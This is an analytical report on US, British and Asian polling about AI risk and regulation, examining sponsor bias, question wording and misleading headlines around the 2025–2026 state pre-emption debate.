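If fear of extinction were simply part of a general dislike of AI, it should rise and fall with fear for jobs. In YouGov's surveys it mostly hasn't. Workers' concern about their own jobs stayed between 34% and 36% from 2023 to 2026, while concern about extinction fell and recovered. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points, just as the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their industry was falling. (That share was 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 41% in April 2026.)

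One result that doesn't fit comes from the December 2024 survey, in which 72% were not concerned about losing their job or hours, according to MarketingProfs. That leaves at most 28% who were, in the same survey that had the lowest concern about extinction. But the 72% may include people without jobs, so it isn't safe to add this result to the series.

Quinnipiac University also found a rise where YouGov found none. The share of workers concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The 2025 poll included 867 workers and the 2026 poll 800, so the margin of error on the change between them is at most 6 points, and the 9-point rise is unlikely to be chance. Quinnipiac's question is about the whole job disappearing, while YouGov's also covers cuts in hours or pay, and the two pollsters reach people differently. It is hard to say which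 gives the better picture.

People have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on other people's jobs. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, perhaps because its figure was already high.

These figures are all national totals. Whether two totals move together or apart, they don't show if the same people hold both fears. Someone who is very worried about extinction may well be worried about work too. Readers could tell only if a pollster published the answers to one question broken down by the answers to the other.

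### Changes within the United States

The overall figure in a poll can stay flat while groups within it move apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If three in ten Americans are liberals, their shift alone would add almost 6 points to the national figure.

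The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. A YouGov survey of about 1,100 people might include 300 liberals, which would give their result a margin of error of about ±7 points. Even if both surveys included only that many liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about ±10 points.

This looks like a partisan divide that has only recently begun. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In earlier years, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. The figures are consistent with liberals having since learned more about the risk, but also with their having come to associate AI with President Trump and the technology executives around him.

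Young adults have also become more negative about AI. In Gallup's series, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise in the last year exceeds sampling error if each year's margin of error for young adults was below about 8 points (11/√2). Over the same year, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The series gives little support to accelerationists who hope that young people will grow up to like AI.

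### The news of September 2026

Several of the most quoted polls, including those by Politico, Quinnipiac University and CBS News, come from September 2026, when warnings from AI company leaders and warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers interviews from 18 to 21 September. Such polls may reflect either a lasting change in opinion or a temporary alarm that faded by October.

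The clearest before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac University's question about harm in daily life, and it shows no effect. The change from March to September was −2 points, give or take 4.7, so the true change probably lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. Six months of news, ending with the warnings, probably didn't make Americans much more negative on this measure. The result doesn't rule out an effect on fear of extinction, because a person may become frightened of a rogue AI and still expect chatbots to be useful at work.

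No comparison that good exists for extinction. YouGov's 45% dates from early April, five months before the warnings, and the extinction questions in the Politico and Quinnipiac University polls appear to have been new. The rise among liberals could have happened at any time since 2023. So nobody can say how much of the 63% or the 73% is due to the news.

Opinion can also shift without any such event. Axios reports that over 70% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov in May that AI was advancing too quickly, and that the figure was 63% in July. If the wording was the same, opinion fell by at least 7 points in two months, more than chance should produce. A jump of similar size in one September poll would therefore be weak evidence that the warnings had changed opinion.

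To tell a lasting change from a passing one, a pollster needs to ask the same question at least three times, before a news event, during it, and some months later. If the figure rises and then returns to its old level, people were reacting to the news. If it stays up, the change may be lasting, or more bad news in the meantime could be keeping the figure high. The pollster should also repeat an unrelated question, such as one about nuclear war. If concern about nuclear war rises by the same amount, people may be more anxious about everything.

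The best precedent is from 2023. YouGov ran its first extinction poll within two weeks of the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and 46% were concerned. That figure fell by 10 points over the next twenty months. Concern could fall similarly after September 2026, but the decline in 2023 and 2024 was slow, and by April 2026 concern had recovered without these warnings.

There are few later readings so far. On 5 November, YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) repeated the question that had got 49% negative answers in January and 46% in April. The earlier figures come from long surveys, while this was a stand-alone daily question, so the fairest comparison is with other daily questions. By early December, no pollster appears to have repeated a September question about extinction. For general attitudes, the Annenberg Public Policy Center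 is well placed to settle the matter. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the spring survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country and 17% a positive one. A third survey, together with the summer one, would give readings from before and after the news.

### Britain and the United States

Comparisons between countries need the same four things to match, and they are easier to get wrong. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 British adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 75% were. Quinnipiac University asked Americans a similar question, about whether AI *could* threaten human survival, and 73% were concerned. Judging by these two polls, the countries hardly differ, although one poll was online and the other probably by telephone, and they were nine months apart. Comparing the British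 figure with YouGov's next American one, 45%, would be misleading because the American question was whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race.

The share who were "very" concerned was 29% in Britain and 38% in the United States. The gap might reflect a real difference in strength of feeling, or the September news might have affected the American poll.

Britain also has an official series, because the Office for National Statistics includes questions about AI in its regular survey of adults in Great Britain, as in August 2025 (ONS, 2025). In June 2026, ONS (2026) found that 81% thought AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent and 63% mentioned cybercrime. About 41% said AI could have no positive impact on their lives. None of these results is about extinction, so the series can track unease about AI but not the extinction-risk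 view.

British opinion seems to be moving in the same direction as American opinion. *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, from the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, reports that British adults increasingly believe AI's risks outweigh its benefits. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the September warnings, so it has the same timing problem as the American polls.

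### Whether Asian publics are more accelerationist

People often say that Asia is enthusiastic about AI while the West is afraid of it, and global surveys do find a large gap. In the 2024 edition of a yearly survey of about 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 39% in the United States expected more good than harm from AI. Axios cites Stanford University data, drawn from the same yearly survey, in which the global share rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

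Respondents to the survey agree or disagree with the statement that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and this acquiescence bias may be stronger in some countries than in others. Suppose that 5% of Americans would agree with any statement. Then about 36% of the other Americans sincerely agree with this one. If sincere opinion in China were the same, 74% of Chinese respondents would have to agree with any statement to produce a result of 83%. That is not believable, so acquiescence bias can explain only part of the gap.

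The samples are a second problem. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as China, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. If such people made up 60% of a country's adults and 83% of them agreed, but only half of everyone else did, a poll that reached only the first group would report 83% when the national figure was about 70%. That is a large error, but agreement would still be far higher than in the United States.

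Translation can shift results as well. The French word *concerné*, for example, looks like "concerned" but usually means "affected", so a careless translator could turn a question about worry into one about personal involvement. Pollsters try to catch such mistakes by having a second translator translate the question back into the original language. This works less well for "extinction", which may be translated correctly but still remind people of science fiction in one language and biology in another.

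People in different countries also use answer scales differently. In 1995 the psychologist Chuansheng Chen and his colleagues reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than students in the United States and Canada. This could affect the results of Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, in which 50% of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. Most South Koreans chose the middle answer, that they were equally concerned and excited. They may have mixed feelings or may prefer moderate answers. A pollster can test this by describing an imaginary person, such as a man who reads about the dangers of AI every week but sleeps well, and asking respondents in every country to rate how concerned he is. If South Koreans rate him as less concerned than Americans do, the two groups are using the scale differently.

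Even allowing for all this, people in China, India and some other Asian countries are probably more optimistic about AI than Americans. Dreksler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about China and India, though they warn against generalizing from research that mostly covers North America and Europe. Feelings about AI are also mixed in South Korea, so the optimism doesn't extend to all of Asia.

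People can be optimistic about AI products without being accelerationists, and even in the United States most optimists see no need to speed AI up. A person in Jakarta who loves a translation app may want strict rules for the company that makes it, and may be optimistic partly because they expect the government to impose them.

A better test would be to ask people about speed or restrictions in the same words everywhere. The closest thing is Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on safety and innovation, which included China and India. The preference for safety was especially strong in the United States, which fits the idea that Americans are unusually cautious but doesn't show that a majority anywhere in Asia wants AI to go faster. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public in several Asian countries on whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at the right pace, so for now the claim that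 Asians are more accelerationist is mostly an inference from how much they like AI products.

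## Judging who paid for a poll and what its headline claims

In November 2025, four polls asked Americans whether Washington or the states should make the rules on AI. Support for the option that favored Washington ranged from 19% to 71%. Groups that had already taken a side paid for three of the four polls, and they could influence the results through their choice of questions, without falsifying any answers.

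### Who pays for AI polls

Groups that want stricter rules commission much of the polling on advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), for example, says in its June 2026 report that it "conducts independent research and polling". In *New Polling* (2026), a press release about closely fought elections, it says that it teaches policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". Its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation, and one of the Network's presidents used the poll in that release to argue that "we need AI legislation now". Both of AIPI's descriptions of itself may be accurate, but the report doesn't mention the campaigning or name a funder.

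The Future of Life Institute aims to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks", and called its own survey results "a clear mandate" for caution. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, has commissioned YouGov polls there.

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative group, says it is "sounding the alarm about America's marriage and family crisis" and asks readers for donations to support that work. It opposes a proposal to block state AI laws, largely because some of those laws protect children. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that also asks for donations, led a coalition of more than 250 groups against the same proposal.

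On the industry side, TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) describes its sponsor as a "network of tech CEOs and senior executives". The polling firm Morning Consult did the interviews. Much more industry money goes to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* lists its backers as Andreessen's firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. It reportedly started with more than $100 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the super PAC's donors as pushing for rapid AI development. But the super PAC told CNBC that it wasn't against state laws, and pointed to its support for New York's.

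News organizations and universities usually have nothing to gain from a particular answer. Pew Research Center says its research is meant to help "the public, media and decision-makers understand important topics". Fox News (2026) has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together, which makes it harder for a question to favor one party. News organizations want readers, so they may prefer a dramatic question, but the result can be dramatic in either direction.

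The polling firm's name is a poor guide to who commissioned a poll. YouGov, for example, asks its own questions about AI and also conducts polls for the IFS. A sponsor's interest in the result is a good reason to read the questionnaire rather than ignore the answers.

### Shaping a result without falsifying it

A sponsor first decides which subjects a poll covers. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked voters about startups, jobs, China and national security, but not about harm to children. The IFS often asks about children. Both sets of questions cover real concerns but leave out the topics that best support the other side.

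Question order matters too, because a sponsor can remind respondents of its preferred arguments before asking the main question. Before asking whether states should make AI laws, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked whether people trusted technology companies to make safety a priority (12% did), whether those companies had too much influence, and whether people worried more about too little regulation of AI or too much. TechNet primed its respondents in the opposite direction by first asking how concerning it was that China "could be winning the race" and whether a national standard was important for keeping the country competitive.

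One-sided statements can add many points to the support a poll finds. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a May 2025 survey done for that group, which advises parents on media and technology. In the survey, 59% of voters opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and 81% agreed that AI is exciting and risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement includes an argument against the ban, and agreement with it was 22 points higher than opposition to the ban.

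A sponsor can also make one option sound more appealing than the other. The AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy: "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and preserving the country's advantage, or giving developers freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Respondents chose the first by 71% to 17%. The goals don't conflict, and few people will rank anything above keeping powerful technology from an enemy. An accelerationist who wants America to beat China might also choose the first option.

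Some questions combine two things. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, written for the Rainey Center, a think tank, reports that 81% of voters want the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Someone who wants job protection but no regulation can't answer the two parts separately.

Finally, the sponsor decides what to publicize. The press release for Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025) listed many results but left out the most straightforward one, that voters favored letting states make AI laws, 52% to 35%. The margin may have seemed too small to be useful. Anyone could still find the figure in the topline, which Demand Progress published, but sponsors who keep their toplines private can hide weak results completely.

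Suppose a sponsor asks the same question in five separate polls of 1,000 people and publishes only the most favorable result. If opinion is evenly split, chance alone will make that result about 1.8 points too high on average. Trying five different wordings and publishing only the most favorable result could easily add 10 or 20 points.

Some sponsors test arguments openly. America's New Majority Project found in a 2024 poll that bringing up China raised support for fast AI development. It published the results with a section called "How to use this data", which advised that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions". Such a poll shows campaigners which arguments persuade people, but the support measured before respondents hear an argument is a better guide to what people already think.

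### One issue, four wordings

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the White House feared a rapid increase in state AI laws, and that its adviser David Sacks thought conflicting rules could make the United States lose the race with China. Opponents feared that pre-emption would remove protections without replacing them. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025, but that November House Republicans considered adding one to the annual military spending bill.

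The Institute for Family Studies, Demand Progress and TechNet all published polls around this time. YouGov conducted the interviews for the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* and also asked an independent question of its own, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025).

| Poll (November 2025) | Question | Favors Washington | Favors the states | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
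| TechNet, 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies"? | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress, 2,257 likely voters | Should states be allowed to make their own laws regulating AI? | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies, about 1,000 voters | Support or oppose adding to a military spending bill a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence"? | 19% | 57% | 24% |
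| YouGov, 14,928 adults | Support or oppose Washington "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI"? | 34% | 36% | 30% |

Leaving out undecided people, 71% favored Washington in the TechNet poll, 40% in the Demand Progress poll, 25% in the IFS poll and 49% in the YouGov poll. YouGov's figure, the independent one, is almost exactly halfway between the highest and the lowest.

TechNet's question never says that state laws would be void. "50 individual states mandating" sounds like chaos, and people who would like a national policy with room for state additions have to choose the national option. Demand Progress offered that middle position later in its own poll. Of those still answering, 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 34% wanted a single national standard with no additions. So 87% accepted a national standard of some kind, while most of them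 didn't want to shut out the states. (About a third of the sample had gone by the last question, apparently because people quit, so the later figures may describe the more patient voters.)

The IFS question has the opposite problem. It asks about putting an unrelated rule in a military spending bill, which a voter may object to whatever they think of state AI laws. YouGov did the interviews for the IFS poll, so its own question is a useful comparison. Opposition was 57% with the military bill and 36% without it. The IFS poll covered voters and YouGov's own poll covered all adults, which may explain part of the gap, but the bill and the word "Congress" probably explain much of it.

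AIPI's June 2026 poll shows how TechNet and the IFS could both get large majorities. When it gave voters three positions, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 50% said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Voters in that last group will tend to say yes when asked whether the country needs a national policy, but no when asked about blocking the states with no federal rules in sight.

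AIPI added the 50% to the 20% and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could add the same 50% to the 16% and report that two thirds would accept federal rules replacing state ones. Respondents weren't asked what should happen to state laws after Congress acts, so their answers don't show which sum is better.

Independent polls from 2026 are consistent with this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) repeated its question about blocking state laws and found 31% in support, 40% opposed and 30% unsure. Americans therefore seem to want federal leadership but also, by a modest margin, to oppose a ban on state laws. These results support neither TechNet's "vast majority" nor the 3-to-1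 margin in the IFS poll.

TechNet's poll also measured how much its arguments mattered. After the main question, TechNet asked each respondent a dozen more. Nearly all of these contained arguments for a national standard, and only one mentioned an argument for state laws. TechNet then noted that people sometimes change their minds during a survey and asked the main question again. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. In June 2025, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had used almost the same design and found a rise from 71% to 76%. TechNet put the higher figure in its headline both times. But the arguments added only 4 or 5 points, so TechNet's large majority came mainly from the choice offered in the main question.

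### AIPI's critics and its answer

Critics have called AIPI's questions slanted. One commenter on an early poll thought that many of the multi-paragraph questions were slanted toward caution, but pointed out that plenty of short ones weren't, and doubted that any fair rewording would reverse the results.

AIPI's first defense is that YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions in 2023 and got similar answers. That doesn't rebut the charge of slanted wording, because YouGov used the same wording and a biased question will produce biased answers on any panel.

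AIPI's June 2026 report is a better reply. AIPI published every question and tested support for federal oversight in eight ways, five as choices between two approaches and three as support-or-oppose questions. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and oversight won by at least 5 to 2 each time, so a single badly worded question can't explain the result. But the eight questions describe somewhat different policies, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

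The report also claims "balanced framing" and "no advocacy-push items", and says that most policy choices set each option against its strongest objection. The questions only partly meet these standards. In the choice that produced the 78%, the option with guardrails lists the dangers it would prevent, while the "no regulation" option gives no reason to choose it, such as faster medical progress. Another question asks respondents to agree or disagree with a single statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Andreessen would reject the first half, and people who agree with only one half can't say so.

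Question order may also have raised the share of respondents who said they were more concerned than excited about AI, which was 56%. AIPI asked this in question 24. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had already answered questions about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and losing control of AI.

AIPI also overstates one of its own results. A chart heading says that among Republicans, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%". But elsewhere in the report, 61% of Republicans chose government-led safety standards and 49% supported shared standards with other countries. Readers can catch this only because AIPI published the figures.

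### Headlines that go further than the question

Headline writers often report a worry as if it were a belief. Toscano and Stone reported for the IFS that 71% of Americans "hold a negative view of how AI will affect society". But 35 of those 71 percentage points came from people who picked the word "concerning" to describe AI. Someone can find AI concerning and still expect it to do more good than harm. When YouGov asked directly about AI's effects on society in April 2026, 46% expected them to be negative.

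TechNet's press release announced that almost 70% of voters "are Concerned that Other Countries are Moving Faster in AI". The question was how concerned voters were that other countries were moving faster, which treats it as a fact. Earlier in the same poll, 48% had said that the United States was leading the AI race, so at least 17% of voters (69 + 48 − 100) must have given both answers. They may have feared that rivals were catching up, but the headline implies that they think America is behind.

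The word "risk" can disappear in a similar way. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. A Russian state news agency reported in a Chinese-language headline that most Americans think the risk is real. That is defensible, but it could easily be repeated as a claim that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, when only 17% called this almost certain. Headlines can also understate a result. The Argument's "25% of voters think AI could end humanity" describes people who called extinction likely, and many more would presumably have said that it could happen.

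Articles about polls often present mixed results as rejection. The IFS article on the military bill claims that "majorities across parties" oppose blocking state laws, but only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 25% in favor and 32% unsure. Toscano and Stone's claim that Americans are skeptical of accelerationism also presents mixed results as rejection.

Some headlines misstate what the pollster asked. TechNet announced that Americans "Overwhelmingly Prefer Congress — Not Individual States or Other Entities". The answer options were Congress, the president and "someone else", with no option for the states, and 49% chose Congress. TechNet also reported that 68% think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. Respondents had agreed that these authorities should not set *national* security standards, which few people would expect a local government to do.

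*Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans* (Mitchell, 2026) bases its headline on an IFS poll in which 82% of respondents wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety. Respondents could want that without supporting a particular draft. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the order President Trump signed on 2 June asked developers to submit their models voluntarily. When AIPI offered a choice that month, 65% wanted required review and 22% wanted voluntary review, so the signed order may have disappointed many of the 82%.

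A headline can also misdescribe the people polled. Demand Progress reported that 79% of "Independent voters" wanted Democratic leaders to oppose pre-emption. According to the poll's topline, the pollster put that question only to people who called themselves Democrats. The "independents" were apparently a small group of these people whom the pollster had classified as independent in some other way. Judging by the overall figures, they made up less than a fifth of the 747 people asked.

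The word "overwhelming" is a warning sign in itself. TechNet used it for 49%, the IFS for 57%, the Future of Life Institute for 73% and AIPI for 81%.

### How campaigners use the figures

A poll can seem more authoritative when it is cited without details such as its sponsor. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites "a May 2025 survey of likely voters" in which more than 70% wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. That sentence doesn't name a sponsor, though the description closely matches the Common Sense Media poll. A column reprinted in QOSHE's *The Trump administration wants to take the seat belts off AI* (2025) says that "polling has found" 3-to-1 opposition to AI moratoriums. The Institute for Family Studies reported the same margin in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, with 55%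 opposed, 18% in favor and 27% unsure. Readers of either passage wouldn't know that the poll came from a group involved in the policy dispute.

The industry does the same. When Leading the Future launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI law in November 2025, the head of its advocacy arm claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform approach, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). TechNet's poll supports that claim, but YouGov's poll, taken two days after the launch, found that about as many people opposed blocking state laws as supported it.

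Groups sometimes use polls to put pressure on particular politicians. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes pre-emption, surveyed the home districts of the two members of Congress behind a pre-emption bill and announced "widespread opposition to their AI agenda". Its press release says the bill would open a "mile-wide legal loophole for Big Tech". To judge the poll, a reader needs to know whether respondents heard a similar description of the bill.

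Campaigners also collect other people's polls. A memo by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) mixes advocacy polls with Fox News results. It states that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than 3 to 1. Annenberg's poll found that people wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead, also by more than 3 to 1. The two polls asked different questions, one about trust and the other about who should lead, but a legislator who saw only one of these figures would be badly misled.

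### A checklist, applied to one poll

In June 2026, Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* reported that 68% of Americans support a formal review process for advanced AI models. The figure comes from AIPI's June poll. The following nine checks, done in order, show how much of the claim is sound.

1. Who paid for it? AIPI did, and it wants more public oversight of AI. It also wrote and ran the questionnaire itself, so the wording needs a close look.

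2. Which population does it describe? AIPI polled likely voters, so "Americans" is wrong. The difference could matter, because younger people vote less and were less keen on oversight. On a similar question, 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

3. Where did the respondents come from? They were volunteers from opt-in panels, so the real error could be larger than the published ±4.2 points.

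4. When did the interviews take place? They took place on 10 and 11 June, about a week after Trump's order on voluntary testing. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Safety reviews were in the news, which may have raised support.

5. What was the exact question? AIPI mentioned officials who feared red tape and others who wanted a review like the one for new drugs, then asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" The 68% expressed a preference between two options. A separate question on whether people supported a formal review got 65%.

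6. What were the options? One was a formal review before wide release. The other was "light-touch oversight", in which the government would step in "mainly after problems occur". People could also say they weren't sure, and 12% did. Nobody could choose testing by independent experts outside government, which might have drawn people away from both.

7. What came before it? The four previous questions were all about government testing or review, and two of them mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks. One asked about almost the same formal review, so people who had just supported it had a reason to be consistent. The 68% and the 65% shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

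8. Is the full topline public? It is, with the wording and the results by party. Without it, the previous three checks would be impossible.

9. Does an independent poll agree? In April, YouGov found that 75% wanted AI to be more regulated. In June and July, Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The closest match is a University of Maryland survey by CISSM, a center for security studies, which had people judge arguments for and against regulation first. In that survey, 79% favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use. None of these questions is the same as AIPI's, but they all point in the same direction.

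A more accurate headline would be "Two thirds of likely voters prefer safety reviews of advanced AI to light-touch oversight". The radio station's headline names the wrong population and uses the wrong verb, but its main point holds up. TechNet's claim that Americans prefer Congress to the states would have failed the sixth check.
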